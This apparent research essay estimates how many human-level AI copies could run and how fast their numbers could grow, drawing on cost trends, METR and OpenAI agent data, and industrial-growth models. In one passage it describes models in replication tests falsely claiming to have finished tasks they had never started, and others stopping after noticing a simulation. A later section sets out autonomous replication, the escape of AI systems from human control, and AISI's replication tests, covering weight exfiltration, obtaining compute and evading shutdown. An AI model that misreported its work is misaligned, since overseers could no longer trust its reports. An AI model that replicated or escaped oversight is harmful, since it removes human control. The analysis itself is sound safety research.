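The price of reaching a given score usually falls fastest at the beginning. It is falling at a rate of about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early drop comes from shrinking profits, and a company using its own AI wouldn't benefit from that part.

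If the price fell 13-fold a year, Greenblatt's budget would go from buying 20,000 human-equivalents to buying a million in about 18 months. At the initial rate of 75-fold a year, it would take 11 months. At these rates, the price would fall from ten times an expert's pay to the same level in six to 11 months. Reaching five cents an hour would take over four years at 13-fold a year, and longer if the decline slowed.

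Other estimates of the decline vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of about 3-fold a year for the AIME exam and 24-fold for another set of mathematics problems. In February 2026, Epoch AI put the trend at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, it compared two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. The April 2025 model used about 43 million tokens, and the December 2025 model used about 5 million. Each token cost more on the newer model, so the total cost fell only about 3-fold over those eight months. If the cost fell 5-fold a year, 20,000 human-equivalents would take almost two and a half years to become a million.

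The price of human-level work may fall more slowly than the price of reaching a given test score. Developers may train small models specifically to do well on popular tests. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* says that the report behind the 13-fold estimate acknowledges this limitation. Epoch AI adds that small models distilled from larger ones seem to be more brittle, and that below some size a model may be unable to act as a good general agent. These weaknesses matter because human-level AI has to be good at nearly everything a remote worker does. Still, even the slower estimates suggest that inference scaling would delay cheap human-level copies by a few years at most.

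### What AI agents cost compared with people

The price of using AI can fall rapidly and still be higher than a person's wage. To compare the two directly, people and AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) must do the same work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

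In December 2025, Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used a METR chart to estimate each agent's hourly cost. He took the cost of an attempt at a task and divided it by the time a person needs for that task. An agent that spends $20 on a two-hour task therefore costs $10 an hour, however quickly it finishes. The agents were much cheaper on short tasks than on tasks near the limit of their ability:

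| Worker | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | no clear limit, about $120 |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |

The figures for GPT-5 and o3 may be several times too high, because METR seems to have estimated their prices from those of o1. But they also leave out the cost of redoing failed tasks. Suppose an employer lets an agent try every task first and pays a person to redo the ones it fails. This saves money only if an attempt costs less than the person's pay for the task multiplied by the agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time has to cost less than half as much as the person.

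GPT-5 easily passes this test on 45-minute tasks. An attempt costs about $10 and a person costs $90, so the average cost, including the failures that a person has to redo, is about $55. On two-hour tasks, an attempt and a person each cost $240, and the average cost rises to $360, so the employer would do better to hire the person from the start. The real savings are also smaller than these figures, because someone has to check which attempts failed.

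METR's tasks probably make the agents look better than they are, too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times are closer to those of a new hire or a remote contractor than to those of an employee who knows the project well. Such an employee would finish sooner and cost less per task. The tasks are also much cleaner than most real jobs, and agents do worse on messy ones.

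Ord found that agents able to do longer tasks tended to have higher hourly costs. He called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and warned that practical uses of AI would fall further behind what the best models could do at any price. However, his chart covered only a few models, and he did not plot costs against the models' release dates.

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt disputed the warning. People also charge more for longer tasks, so he thinks the important figure is the AI's cost as a fraction of the human cost. If a new model can do tasks twice as long for twice the money, that fraction stays the same. He suspects that most progress in 2025 was like this, but his charts illustrate the point with made-up data. Ord had already allowed for longer tasks by dividing each cost by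 the task's length, so they disagree about whether the hourly cost is rising. Ord's evidence that it is rising is weak, but Greenblatt's view that it mostly isn't is a guess.

### When people are still the better buy

METR (2026) has since proposed comparing agents with people by each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which it makes as much progress on a problem as a person with the same money. The agent makes more progress than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

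METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work. That is about $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then had several AI models try to beat the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and let each spend about $10,000.

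The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. Two of the older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, did not improve training times by more than random variation. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

This comparison somewhat overstates the agents' cost relative to people. In most runs, 70–90% of the money went on computers for the agents' experiments, whereas METR's figure for people counts only labour. METR thinks a more efficient setup would cut costs considerably without changing the horizons much, because the agents' progress had levelled off.

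A company can't run a cheap agent again and get the same improvement twice. METR compares optimisation to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly and cheaply, but a second trip produces very little. Extra copies of such an agent are a poor investment at almost any price. Human-level AI in Karnofsky's sense could make any improvement a person can, so it wouldn't run out of useful work in this way. METR's result is therefore good evidence that the models it tested weren't yet human-level researchers, but much weaker evidence about what a human-level AI researcher would cost. METR didn't test the models that companies released later in 2026.

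### The price of the best ability

The price of a fixed ability falls quickly, but getting the best performance available at any moment often requires spending more. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes the tension between these trends. A cost estimate for the first human-level AI depends on the price of the best performance, because human-level performance will be the best available at that point.

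OpenAI's researchers show how much people will use the best agents when they have access to them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up 62% in a month. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found that this usage, valued at those prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

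Much of the rise comes from running more agents. They now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 gives about $420 per eight-hour day, or $53 for each hour an agent runs. If 5.7 is an average across researchers, the true figure must be at least $70 an hour, because the heaviest users raise average spending well above the median. Either way, the hourly cost is far below the $300 that Greenblatt assumed for a top expert.

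An hour of an agent's time isn't necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's, though. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents also need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct. Even so, when OpenAI asked researchers what share of their team's staff they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40%.

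Ordinary businesses also tend to move to better models instead of just paying less for the same quality. Between April and November 2026, business users' weekly requests to OpenAI's most capable reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per person, while their requests to all models rose 1.4-fold, according to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*. A company with human-level AI might likewise respond to falling costs by using its chips to run fewer, better copies.

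Greenblatt expects the two prices to matter at the same time. Once AIs that match top experts are cheap, the money that used to buy one of them could buy a substantially superhuman AI. The millions of human-level copies in Karnofsky's argument would then probably share the world's chips with a smaller number of much smarter AIs.

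## How fast could the copies multiply?

Karnofsky described his estimate of several hundred million copies in the Cold Takes post as "just a starting point". The owners of the copies can spend what the copies earn on more hardware, better software can let each chip run more copies, and manufacturers can build more chip factories. Within months, a shortage of chips would probably limit how much hardware the earnings could buy. After that, better software would add more copies than new chips would, at least for a few years.

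### Earnings that pay for more copies

Suppose a copy costs $1 an hour to run and earns $10, so each hour of work pays for ten more. If a company starts with 1,000 copies, collects its fees once a month and spends everything on running more copies, it will have 10,000 copies after one month and 100 million after five. The AI chips that Dean projected for the end of 2026 could run about 80 to 190 million copies around the clock, so 100 million copies would need most or all of them. After six months the company could pay for a billion copies, but those chips could run at most about 190 million.

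The copies would also need customers. A hundred million copies earning $10 an hour around the clock would bring in almost $9 trillion a year, and employers would take time to find that much work for them. Karnofsky expects some of the money to come from trading and inventions, which don't require anyone to hire an AI, but trading profits on that scale would have to come from other people's losses.

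Growth is quickest if the company rents computers, because it pays only for the hours it uses. Buying them takes longer. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives useful figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first post in a 2026 series. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of a data centre, and can do 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. If matching a person takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the server can run 30 copies. At $30 an hour each, they would earn back its cost in about 20 days. (Binder says about a week, which would require higher pay.)

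At a more realistic 5% to 30% of the chips' maximum speed, the server would take between two months and just over a year to earn enough to buy another. Even at the slow end, a company could double its hardware about once a year from earnings alone, if enough chips were for sale.

### Bidding for computers

*Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post, estimated how many human-level AIs there would be at first. Like Karnofsky, it assumed that the AIs would run on only as much computing power as it took to train them. In the comments, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discussed how the price of computing rises when AI companies have plenty of money and chips are scarce. He thought it more useful to ask how many AIs there would be if they ran on most of the world's computers.

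A company whose AIs can do any remote job can outbid other customers for computing power, so he expected it to rent from one cloud provider after another until its AIs were running on computers all over the world. Rivals with similar AIs would barely change the total number of copies but would greatly reduce the profit on each one.

A single company would only have to pay slightly more than the next-best customer for computing, so it might keep most of each copy's $9 hourly profit. But two companies with equally good AIs would each be willing to pay almost $10 an hour for a copy's computing. If the price reached $9, an hour of work would pay for only 1.1 hours of computing. On the monthly schedule above, the population would then take more than six months to double, instead of growing tenfold every month.

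Competition between copies would also reduce what they earn. If a copy's earnings fell from $10 an hour to $5, nobody would pay more than $5 an hour for the computing it needs. Hanson similarly expected uploads' pay to fall as people made more copies.

The lost profit would go to chip owners and chipmakers, who could spend it on new factories. So Karnofsky's cycle of earning and buying would continue, but only as fast as manufacturers could make chips. A huge population of AIs also might not be rich, because if computing costs almost as much as the copies earn, most of the wealth they produce belongs to whoever owns the computers.

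The commenter ryan_b thought the bidding would take longer to start. The AI company can't turn computing into revenue until customers decide to hire its AIs, and a cloud provider can't rent out computers it has already promised to someone else. ryan_b expected the first round of buying to switch only a small fraction of the world's computing to human-level AI, although even that could enormously increase the AI population.

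The post's writers agreed that long-term contracts would tie up some of the supply. They thought human-level AIs might take a substantial time to spread to most computers, because progress might stall at around human level, governments might impose a pause, a war over Taiwan might disrupt chip production, or companies might choose to hold back. Byrnes replied that most of these events would delay the next AI but would not keep the existing one on its developer's computers. He seems to be right about the war and the stall, since neither would stop a company from renting chips that already exist. A government pause could prevent such rentals if it applied to running AIs as well as training them.

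Contracts would cause some delay, but months seem more likely than years, because a provider that could charge several times the agreed price would have a strong incentive to buy out its other customers. Outbidding everyone for the remaining chips would increase the leading company's AI population only about tenfold, and only once, because on Dean's projections it already has about a tenth of the world's AI chips.

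### More copies per chip

Even after renting every chip it can get, a company can run more copies if each one needs less computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates how quickly the "AI population" could grow if copies became more efficient and hardware also expanded.

They found that the price of a given level of ability was falling about tenfold a year. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for a GPT-3.5 model in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. They also estimated that the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. They based this partly on the combined speed of Nvidia's AI chips, which had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. If companies used both gains entirely to run more copies at the same level of ability, the number of copies would grow 25-fold a year (10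 × 2.5).

This calculation counts some progress twice, because cheaper hardware explains part of the fall in prices and is also one reason companies have more hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that computing per dollar improves about 1.35-fold a year. If we remove that improvement from the price trend, the population grows about 18-fold a year.

One of their footnotes implies an even lower figure, with the population growing about 8-fold a year. Running costs scale only with the square root of training compute, so a tenfold improvement in training methods makes a model of the same ability only about three times cheaper to run. The price data are more direct evidence than this argument, though they come from particular tests.

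MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that there might be 100,000 expert-level AI researchers at first. The table shows how long that population would take to overtake the world's roughly 10 million human researchers and then its 8 billion people:

| Growth per year | Basis | Time to 10 million | Time to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25-fold | MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of current trends | 1.4 years | 3.5 years |
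| 18-fold | Same, without counting cheaper hardware twice | 1.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 8-fold | Running costs fall only threefold a year | 2.2 years | 5.4 years |
| 5-fold | Their conservative scenario | 2.9 years | 7.0 years |
| 2.3-fold | More chips, no better software | 5.5 years | 13.6 years |

The conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing by the time AIs match human researchers, and that progress in software and hardware has slowed. Under these assumptions, the AI population still doubles about every five months. But the faster rates may not last long enough to reach the later milestones, since the price of a given ability falls more slowly as that ability gets older.

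MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the AIs' growth rate with that of the number of human researchers, which grows by about 4% a year. The comparison is somewhat unfair to humans because it counts the benefits of better technology for the AIs but not for people, whose tools also improve every year. Correcting for this would still leave a large gap between the two growth rates.

AIs could also do the research that makes AIs cheaper to run, and Karnofsky thinks this could cause explosive growth in their numbers. Whether it does depends on how quickly the research gets harder. If one generation of AIs doubles software efficiency, the next improves it by 50%, the next by 25%, and so on, efficiency levels off at a little under five times where it started. To keep progress from slowing, each doubling of research effort has to at least double efficiency, many times in a row.

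MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that doubling the effort has generally more than doubled performance or efficiency in several areas of software. They think AI research done by AIs has a roughly even chance of continuing to accelerate. If it does, they expect the AIs' total research effort, measured in human researchers, to grow at least 50-fold a year on average over a decade, compared with at least 12-fold if it doesn't. They see plenty of room for improvement, because language models use very roughly 100,000 times as much computing to learn as a human brain does by adulthood.

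The past estimates come from research by people, who mostly had growing supplies of computers for experiments. AI researchers would have to share a limited supply with all the other copies, so an even chance seems somewhat high while chips are scarce.

### Chips, electricity and construction

A population that grows 25-fold a year doubles about 4.6 times. Software accounts for 3.3 of those doublings and hardware for 1.3. Hardware matters more in the long run, because human-level work requires some minimum amount of computing.

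Dean's projections imply that the world's stock of AI chips will grow 2.2-fold during 2026. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the computing power available for running models could keep growing 2.5-fold a year for a decade, which would multiply it by about 10,000.

Electricity makes that growth difficult to sustain. If each H100-equivalent uses about a kilowatt, the 40 million projected for the end of 2026 would use 40 gigawatts, or a little over 1% of the world's electricity. If their number grew 2.5-fold a year, they would need all the electricity the world now generates in about five years. New chips do more computing with the same energy, so the limit would arrive later, but data centres would have to compete with homes and factories for power long before then.

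Human-level AI would give investors a reason to build power stations much faster. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, modelled what would happen to the US economy if AI could suddenly do all human work, including physical work with robots. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, but electricity generation would still take about four years to double and another two to double again. If computing grew 2.5-fold a year, it would increase more than 200-fold in those six years, while electricity generation would only quadruple. Growth in computing would therefore have to slow unless chips became about 60 times more efficient or data centres took a much larger share of the power.

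Factories might eventually expand much faster than they do today. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimated how long robots and factories would take to double in number if they could do so without human labour. They assumed today's physical technology and plentiful AI workers to direct it, and tried two methods:

- US manufacturing produces value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment. If all of it went into more buildings and equipment, they would double in about two years. AIs might run the factories better and cut this to a year or less.
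- A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night might do work worth $240,000 a year, enough to pay for itself in five months. But large numbers of robots would need new factories, which raises the doubling time to one or two years. Replacing the human planners and engineers with AIs might then halve it.

Davidson and Hadshar settle on a doubling time of about a year, although they write "a few years" in one line of their appendix. For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

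They also expect an earlier stage in which AIs direct human workers. Better instructions, better management and office workers switching to manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold. That would help with power stations and data centres, but probably much less with advanced chips, because chip factories use few manual workers and the firms that run them already have expert engineers.

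Binder reached a similar doubling time from more detailed data. US government tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and how much equipment and how many buildings each one uses. He used these to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it reinvested everything it produced. With 2017 production methods, it would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

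*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* suggests that better production methods could roughly double the speed. Its central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months.

These estimates apply to an economy that has already reorganised itself around growth. Binder expects today's economy to need several years for its first doubling, because it makes few of the necessary robots and machine tools. His calculation also assumes that people let the growth happen. He thinks competition between countries would make the growth very hard to stop, but that is a political judgement which the industrial data can't support.

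The world's stock of AI chips already doubles in less than a year, so at first an industrial explosion wouldn't make it grow any faster. But automated industry could keep the stock growing at its present rate by supplying power stations, buildings and machinery, which will otherwise run short.

Advanced chips may be harder to scale up than anything else. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a reader argued that they could be the main bottleneck, perhaps after a few doublings, because chipmaking is very complex and new capacity is slow to build. Binder replied that chips, even if expensive, are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that the industry could compensate for long delays by building more capacity. But he hadn't investigated chipmaking in detail and acknowledged that his data might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. Another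 commenter suggested that only the most advanced chips might be hard to scale up, because they require special lithography machines, and that manufacturers could expand production of older kinds more easily.

A shortage of chips would limit the AI population more than the economy as a whole. An economy can double its steel and electricity while its chip supply lags behind, but the number of AI copies can't grow without more chips or better software. Older kinds of chip would help, though each copy would use more electricity.

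If chips doubled every year and software didn't improve, going from 100 million copies to 8 billion would take a little over six years. If software also cut the computing power each copy needs by a factor of ten every year, the same growth would take about 18 months. Karnofsky's claim that the population could "quickly" reach billions is therefore plausible if software keeps improving at something like its recent rate, but otherwise governments would have years to respond.

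### Copies that spread by themselves

Karnofsky expects people to do the copying because they profit from it. He also considers a more cautious world, where people run human-level AI on only a tiny fraction of their computers. He doesn't think they would be safe even then, because there would be "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he takes from Carl Shulman. A single escaped AI could make a few copies of itself and use their earnings to rent more computers, since there would be little competition for them. Researchers call this autonomous replication, meaning that an AI system obtains computers and runs more copies of itself without human permission.

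The economics of bidding support Karnofsky here. If companies already run human-level AIs on most of the world's chips, they will have bid the price of computing up to almost what a copy can earn. A rogue copy also has to pay to stay hidden, so it would probably lose money. If companies run very few such AIs, computing stays cheap and the rogue copy keeps most of what it earns. But governments that had restricted human-level AI so tightly could probably restrict rogue AIs too, although finding every hidden copy may be harder than regulating a few large companies.

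In 2024, METR found no decisive barrier to rogue AIs reaching a scale of thousands to millions of human-equivalents. This judgement concerns AIs more capable than those of the time, and it doesn't mean that such growth is likely. A million human-equivalents would need roughly 1% of the AI chips projected for the end of 2026. A million is far more than the 12,000 copies Sotala estimated, but far fewer than companies could run.

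Tests of whether AI models have the necessary skills give more direct evidence. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) is a set of such tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It consists of 20 families of tasks, with 65 tasks in total according to the main text (a caption says 86). They cover four abilities:

- obtaining the model's own weights
- getting copies to run on new computers
- obtaining money or computing power
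- keeping access to the new computers and avoiding a return to human control

AISI tested seven leading models in a closed environment, using simulated versions of outside services where it could, and gave them several attempts at each task. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families when allowed ten attempts, and on 9 of the 20 when given only the hardest versions. None of the models could do everything replication would require.

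In AISI's RepliBench tests, AI models did well at tasks with clearly defined steps, such as using a cloud computing provider's website. They could not pass identity checks, and they struggled to get past realistic protections around model weights or to set up copies that would keep running reliably. AISI expected scores on the identity checks to rise soon, because developers had released better image generators since the tests. Overall scores showed a clear upward trend with newer models.

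Ten attempts is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Outside a test, a failed attempt might alert someone, and the AI would have to succeed at every stage. AISI therefore treats failure as better evidence than success, since a model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to combine them.

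Some of the failures may be weak evidence about ability, though. Some models claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started, and others refused to continue after noticing they were in a simulation. The tested models are also old by now, so AISI's results don't rule out that the models of late 2026 could replicate, and the trend suggests these newer models would do considerably better.

Even an AI that could do all of this would probably not get most of the world's chips. Legitimate companies have far more money and can buy chips openly. Governments that knew of a rogue population could press chipmakers and cloud providers to check their customers, and a larger population would be easier to find. Chips bought before any controls would also soon matter less, because if the world's stock keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, today's chips will make up only about a twelfth of the total in three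 years.

Getting rid of every copy would be much harder. Many chips around the world are untracked, and insurgent groups and criminal hacking networks have often survived large efforts to eliminate them. A rogue population might therefore persist for years at a small fraction of the legal population's size. It could do serious damage, but to rival humanity in numbers, as Karnofsky's argument requires, it would have to take over the computers on which companies run their own AIs or get those AIs to join it.

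## Is a million copies worth a million people?

The estimates so far count each human-equivalent as one worker. That is reasonable for a single job, since an AI that can do everything a translator does can fill a translator's job. The assumption is less safe for a million copies, because a large group's output also depends on how much its members differ and how well the work divides.

### Why one copy may be worth several people

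A copy has four advantages over the person whose skills it matches:

- It can work all 168 hours of the week. A copy that is as good and as fast as someone with a 40-hour week therefore does the work of 4.2 people.
- It may think faster. A researcher who helped develop METR's time horizons notes in a clarification for METR (2026) that when AIs solve a task, they are usually much faster than humans. At ten times human speed, a copy would do the work of 42 people.
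- A developer can copy its best model. A firm that hires a million engineers has to take mostly ordinary ones.
- What one copy learns can reach all the others. Once a developer trains a new skill into the weights, every copy that runs on them has it. Today this takes deliberate effort, since a model forgets what it picked up during a task unless someone stores it as notes or trains on it.

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers already compares 24 hours of AI output with a person's eight-hour day, so adjusting it again for working hours would count them twice. Karnofsky's estimate of 317 million copies has no such adjustment, so at human speed those copies would match about 1.3 billion full-time workers.

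### Mistakes that every copy makes

Suppose each person in a group has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote among 101 of them will be right more than 99.99% of the time. Now suppose a million copies of one model all get the same 30% of questions wrong. Their vote will be right 70% of the time, as often as one copy.

Copies of an AI share some mistakes but not all, because their output is partly random and a developer can give them different instructions. Having them vote on an answer helps on short, self-contained problems. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) mentions teams of five agents that reached 89% on a set of small programming exercises. But *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) cites several studies in which the gains from extra agents levelled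 off or reversed, partly because the agents produced redundant work and lacked variety.

More copies can make up for weak skills only if they don't all fail at the same tasks. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks in monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that run its models. If failures on the coding tasks were random and easy to spot, ten attempts at each task would produce at least one success 94% of the time. If the agents always failed at the same three quarters of the tasks, a million attempts would do no better than one. OpenAI's figures don't show which case is closer to the truth. In METR's speedrun test, the agents' progress levelled off, which looks more like the second case.

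A million copies of an AI share far more blind spots than a million people do, though people share some, especially if they had the same teachers. This could matter in a conflict, because a trick that fools one copy may fool all of them, and people could look for such tricks by testing a copy in private.

### Work that can't be divided

Suppose a project takes one person 100 days. Ten of those days go on steps that each depend on the one before, and any number of people can share the other 90 days of work. A team of *n* people then needs 10 + 90/*n* days. Ten people finish in 19 days, a hundred in 10.9, and a million in slightly more than 10. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

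Extra speed gets around the limit because it also shortens the sequential steps. Ten copies working at ten times human speed count as 100 human-equivalents, but they would finish this project in 1.9 days, while 100 people would need 10.9. Multiplying copies by speed therefore understates what fast copies can do on sequential work. Thinking faster helps little, though, if the sequential steps are waits for a drug trial, a chip factory or a training run.

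This limit weakens the argument that a larger population has more power, because doubling a population that already has plenty of workers for its most important projects may not make those projects go much faster. A million people would run into the same limit, so it isn't a reason to prefer them to a million copies.

Anthropic's own research may be an example. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. Yet the test scores of Anthropic's models were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR credited AI with about 80% of that speed-up,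 so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The gap between 12 and 1.7 has several possible explanations. Employees may have overestimated how much the AI helped them, or used it for extra work that wasn't very valuable. Faster workers may also have had to wait for computers to run their experiments. And progress in test scores isn't the same as output. I'm wary of any single explanation, but a large gain in individual productivity doesn't have to produce an equally large gain for the organisation.

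### Experiments with teams of agents

Kim and colleagues ran the most systematic test of whether teams of agents do better than one agent. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together. The others had a coordinator, discussion among all the agents, or both. With six sets of tasks, this made 260 combinations. The teams' success rates, compared with a single agent's, varied enormously:

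| Tasks | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because agents can research different aspects of a company at the same time. Teams with a coordinator got 63% of these tasks right, while single agents got 35%. The Minecraft tasks are mostly short sequences of steps. To craft an object, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though neither job needed a separate agent. The team used up its budget on messages.

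Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. This is only a loose rule, because the statistical model behind it explains a bit over a third of the variation in results. On the office tasks, for example, single agents already succeeded 63% of the time, and one kind of team still did slightly better.

They also found that teams got tasks wrong only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Their error amplification figures are higher because they measure the extra computation that coordination failures caused. Errors were amplified 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams that had a coordinator but no open discussion.

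Every team had the same total computing budget as the single agent it competed with, so each member had less computing to work with. This is the most important detail for Karnofsky's argument, because in his scenario every new copy comes with its own computing power. The experiment shows that dividing a task badly can waste most of what the copies could have done. It tested only models from 2025, and it doesn't show that adding copies with their own computing power would be harmful.

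In 2026, Wu and colleagues tested larger teams by having between 1 and 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose, while total use rose throughout. They call eight the most efficient size, but using fewer tokens doesn't necessarily mean an agent does more or better work, and this part of their study didn't measure quality.

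They attribute the rise to coordination. Eight agents form 28 pairs that might need to communicate, 32 agents form 496, and a million form about 500 billion. Human organisations deal with this through managers and departments, and agents can do the same. When Wu and colleagues gave each agent a role and sent most communication through a coordinator, the teams produced work of competitive quality for a similar number of tokens, but took longer.

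Researchers at OpenAI evidently find it worthwhile to use several agents. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. A researcher can give each agent a separate task, so the agents mostly don't need to coordinate. Likewise, a million copies doing separate jobs would lose much less to coordination than a million copies working on one project.

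### When "human-equivalents" mislead

Readers of Greenblatt's post on inference scaling debated whether human-equivalents are a sound unit. One commenter thought they work well only if an AI has roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as a person. An AI that is very good at running lots of experiments but bad at deep conceptual thinking would be worth many researchers in a field that needs experiments and very few in a field that needs new concepts. The commenter worried that AI might speed up research on making AI more capable much more than research on making it safe.

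Greenblatt replied that he was counting AIs at least as good as top experts at practically everything. Such an AI could replace a person in any role, so counting it in human-equivalents would give a lower bound on what it could do. The commenter pointed out that an AI could be 10% better than people at conceptual work and 1,000% better at fast, parallel work, which would greatly change what research got done. Greenblatt agreed, and accepted that human-equivalents don't necessarily make sense as a unit for earlier, less capable AIs, and that those AIs might be very important because they could already speed up AI research.

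Greenblatt's lower bound holds for one copy in one job. It may not hold for a million copies, because they could lose more to shared mistakes than a million experts would. It also doesn't apply to the headcounts for 2025 and 2026, which describe AIs that can do only some jobs. Seven million digital workers that can translate but can't run a factory couldn't do all the work of a country of seven million people.

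In a 2022 forum reply to Karnofsky, a commenter doubted that anyone could put hundreds of millions of new workers to use within about a year. A manager who suddenly received a million staff would first have to write job descriptions and build a hierarchy. Research also doesn't make money until someone turns it into prototypes, finds parts, runs trials, gets approval from regulators and sells the product, while competitors lobby to stop it.

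The reply also gave reasons why this might not be so hard. Scientific research may divide into fairly independent projects, more capable AIs could supervise the rest, and companies would have years of experience with weaker AI before human-level AI arrived. Companies and governments might also start with work that is easy to organise at scale, such as mining or drone surveillance. I find the point about supervision the most convincing, because a company that can copy workers can copy managers too. But it can't copy regulators or customers, so the doubt about products seems stronger than the doubt about management.

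This is mainly a problem for Karnofsky's premise about earnings. The copies might take several years to become rich, even if they quickly became numerous. The 2022 reply didn't reject his conclusion, since its writer found an AI takeover plausible and thought it didn't depend on such large numbers.

### Is there a "merely human-level" stage?

Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs matching people, but the AIs of late 2026 are far ahead of people in some areas and behind in others. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

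METR's results from November 2026 are similarly uneven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

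A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for that long, or that it could hold a job. The number is also imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible error in METR's human completion times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which gives a range of 12 to 62 hours here. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

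Horizons for everyday work inside AI companies are much shorter. OpenAI's agents succeed at slightly under half of research tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably around two hours. Employers often need more reliability. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the horizon at an 80% success rate at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. Part of the gap arises because METR's human times are closer to a newcomer's than to an experienced employee's.

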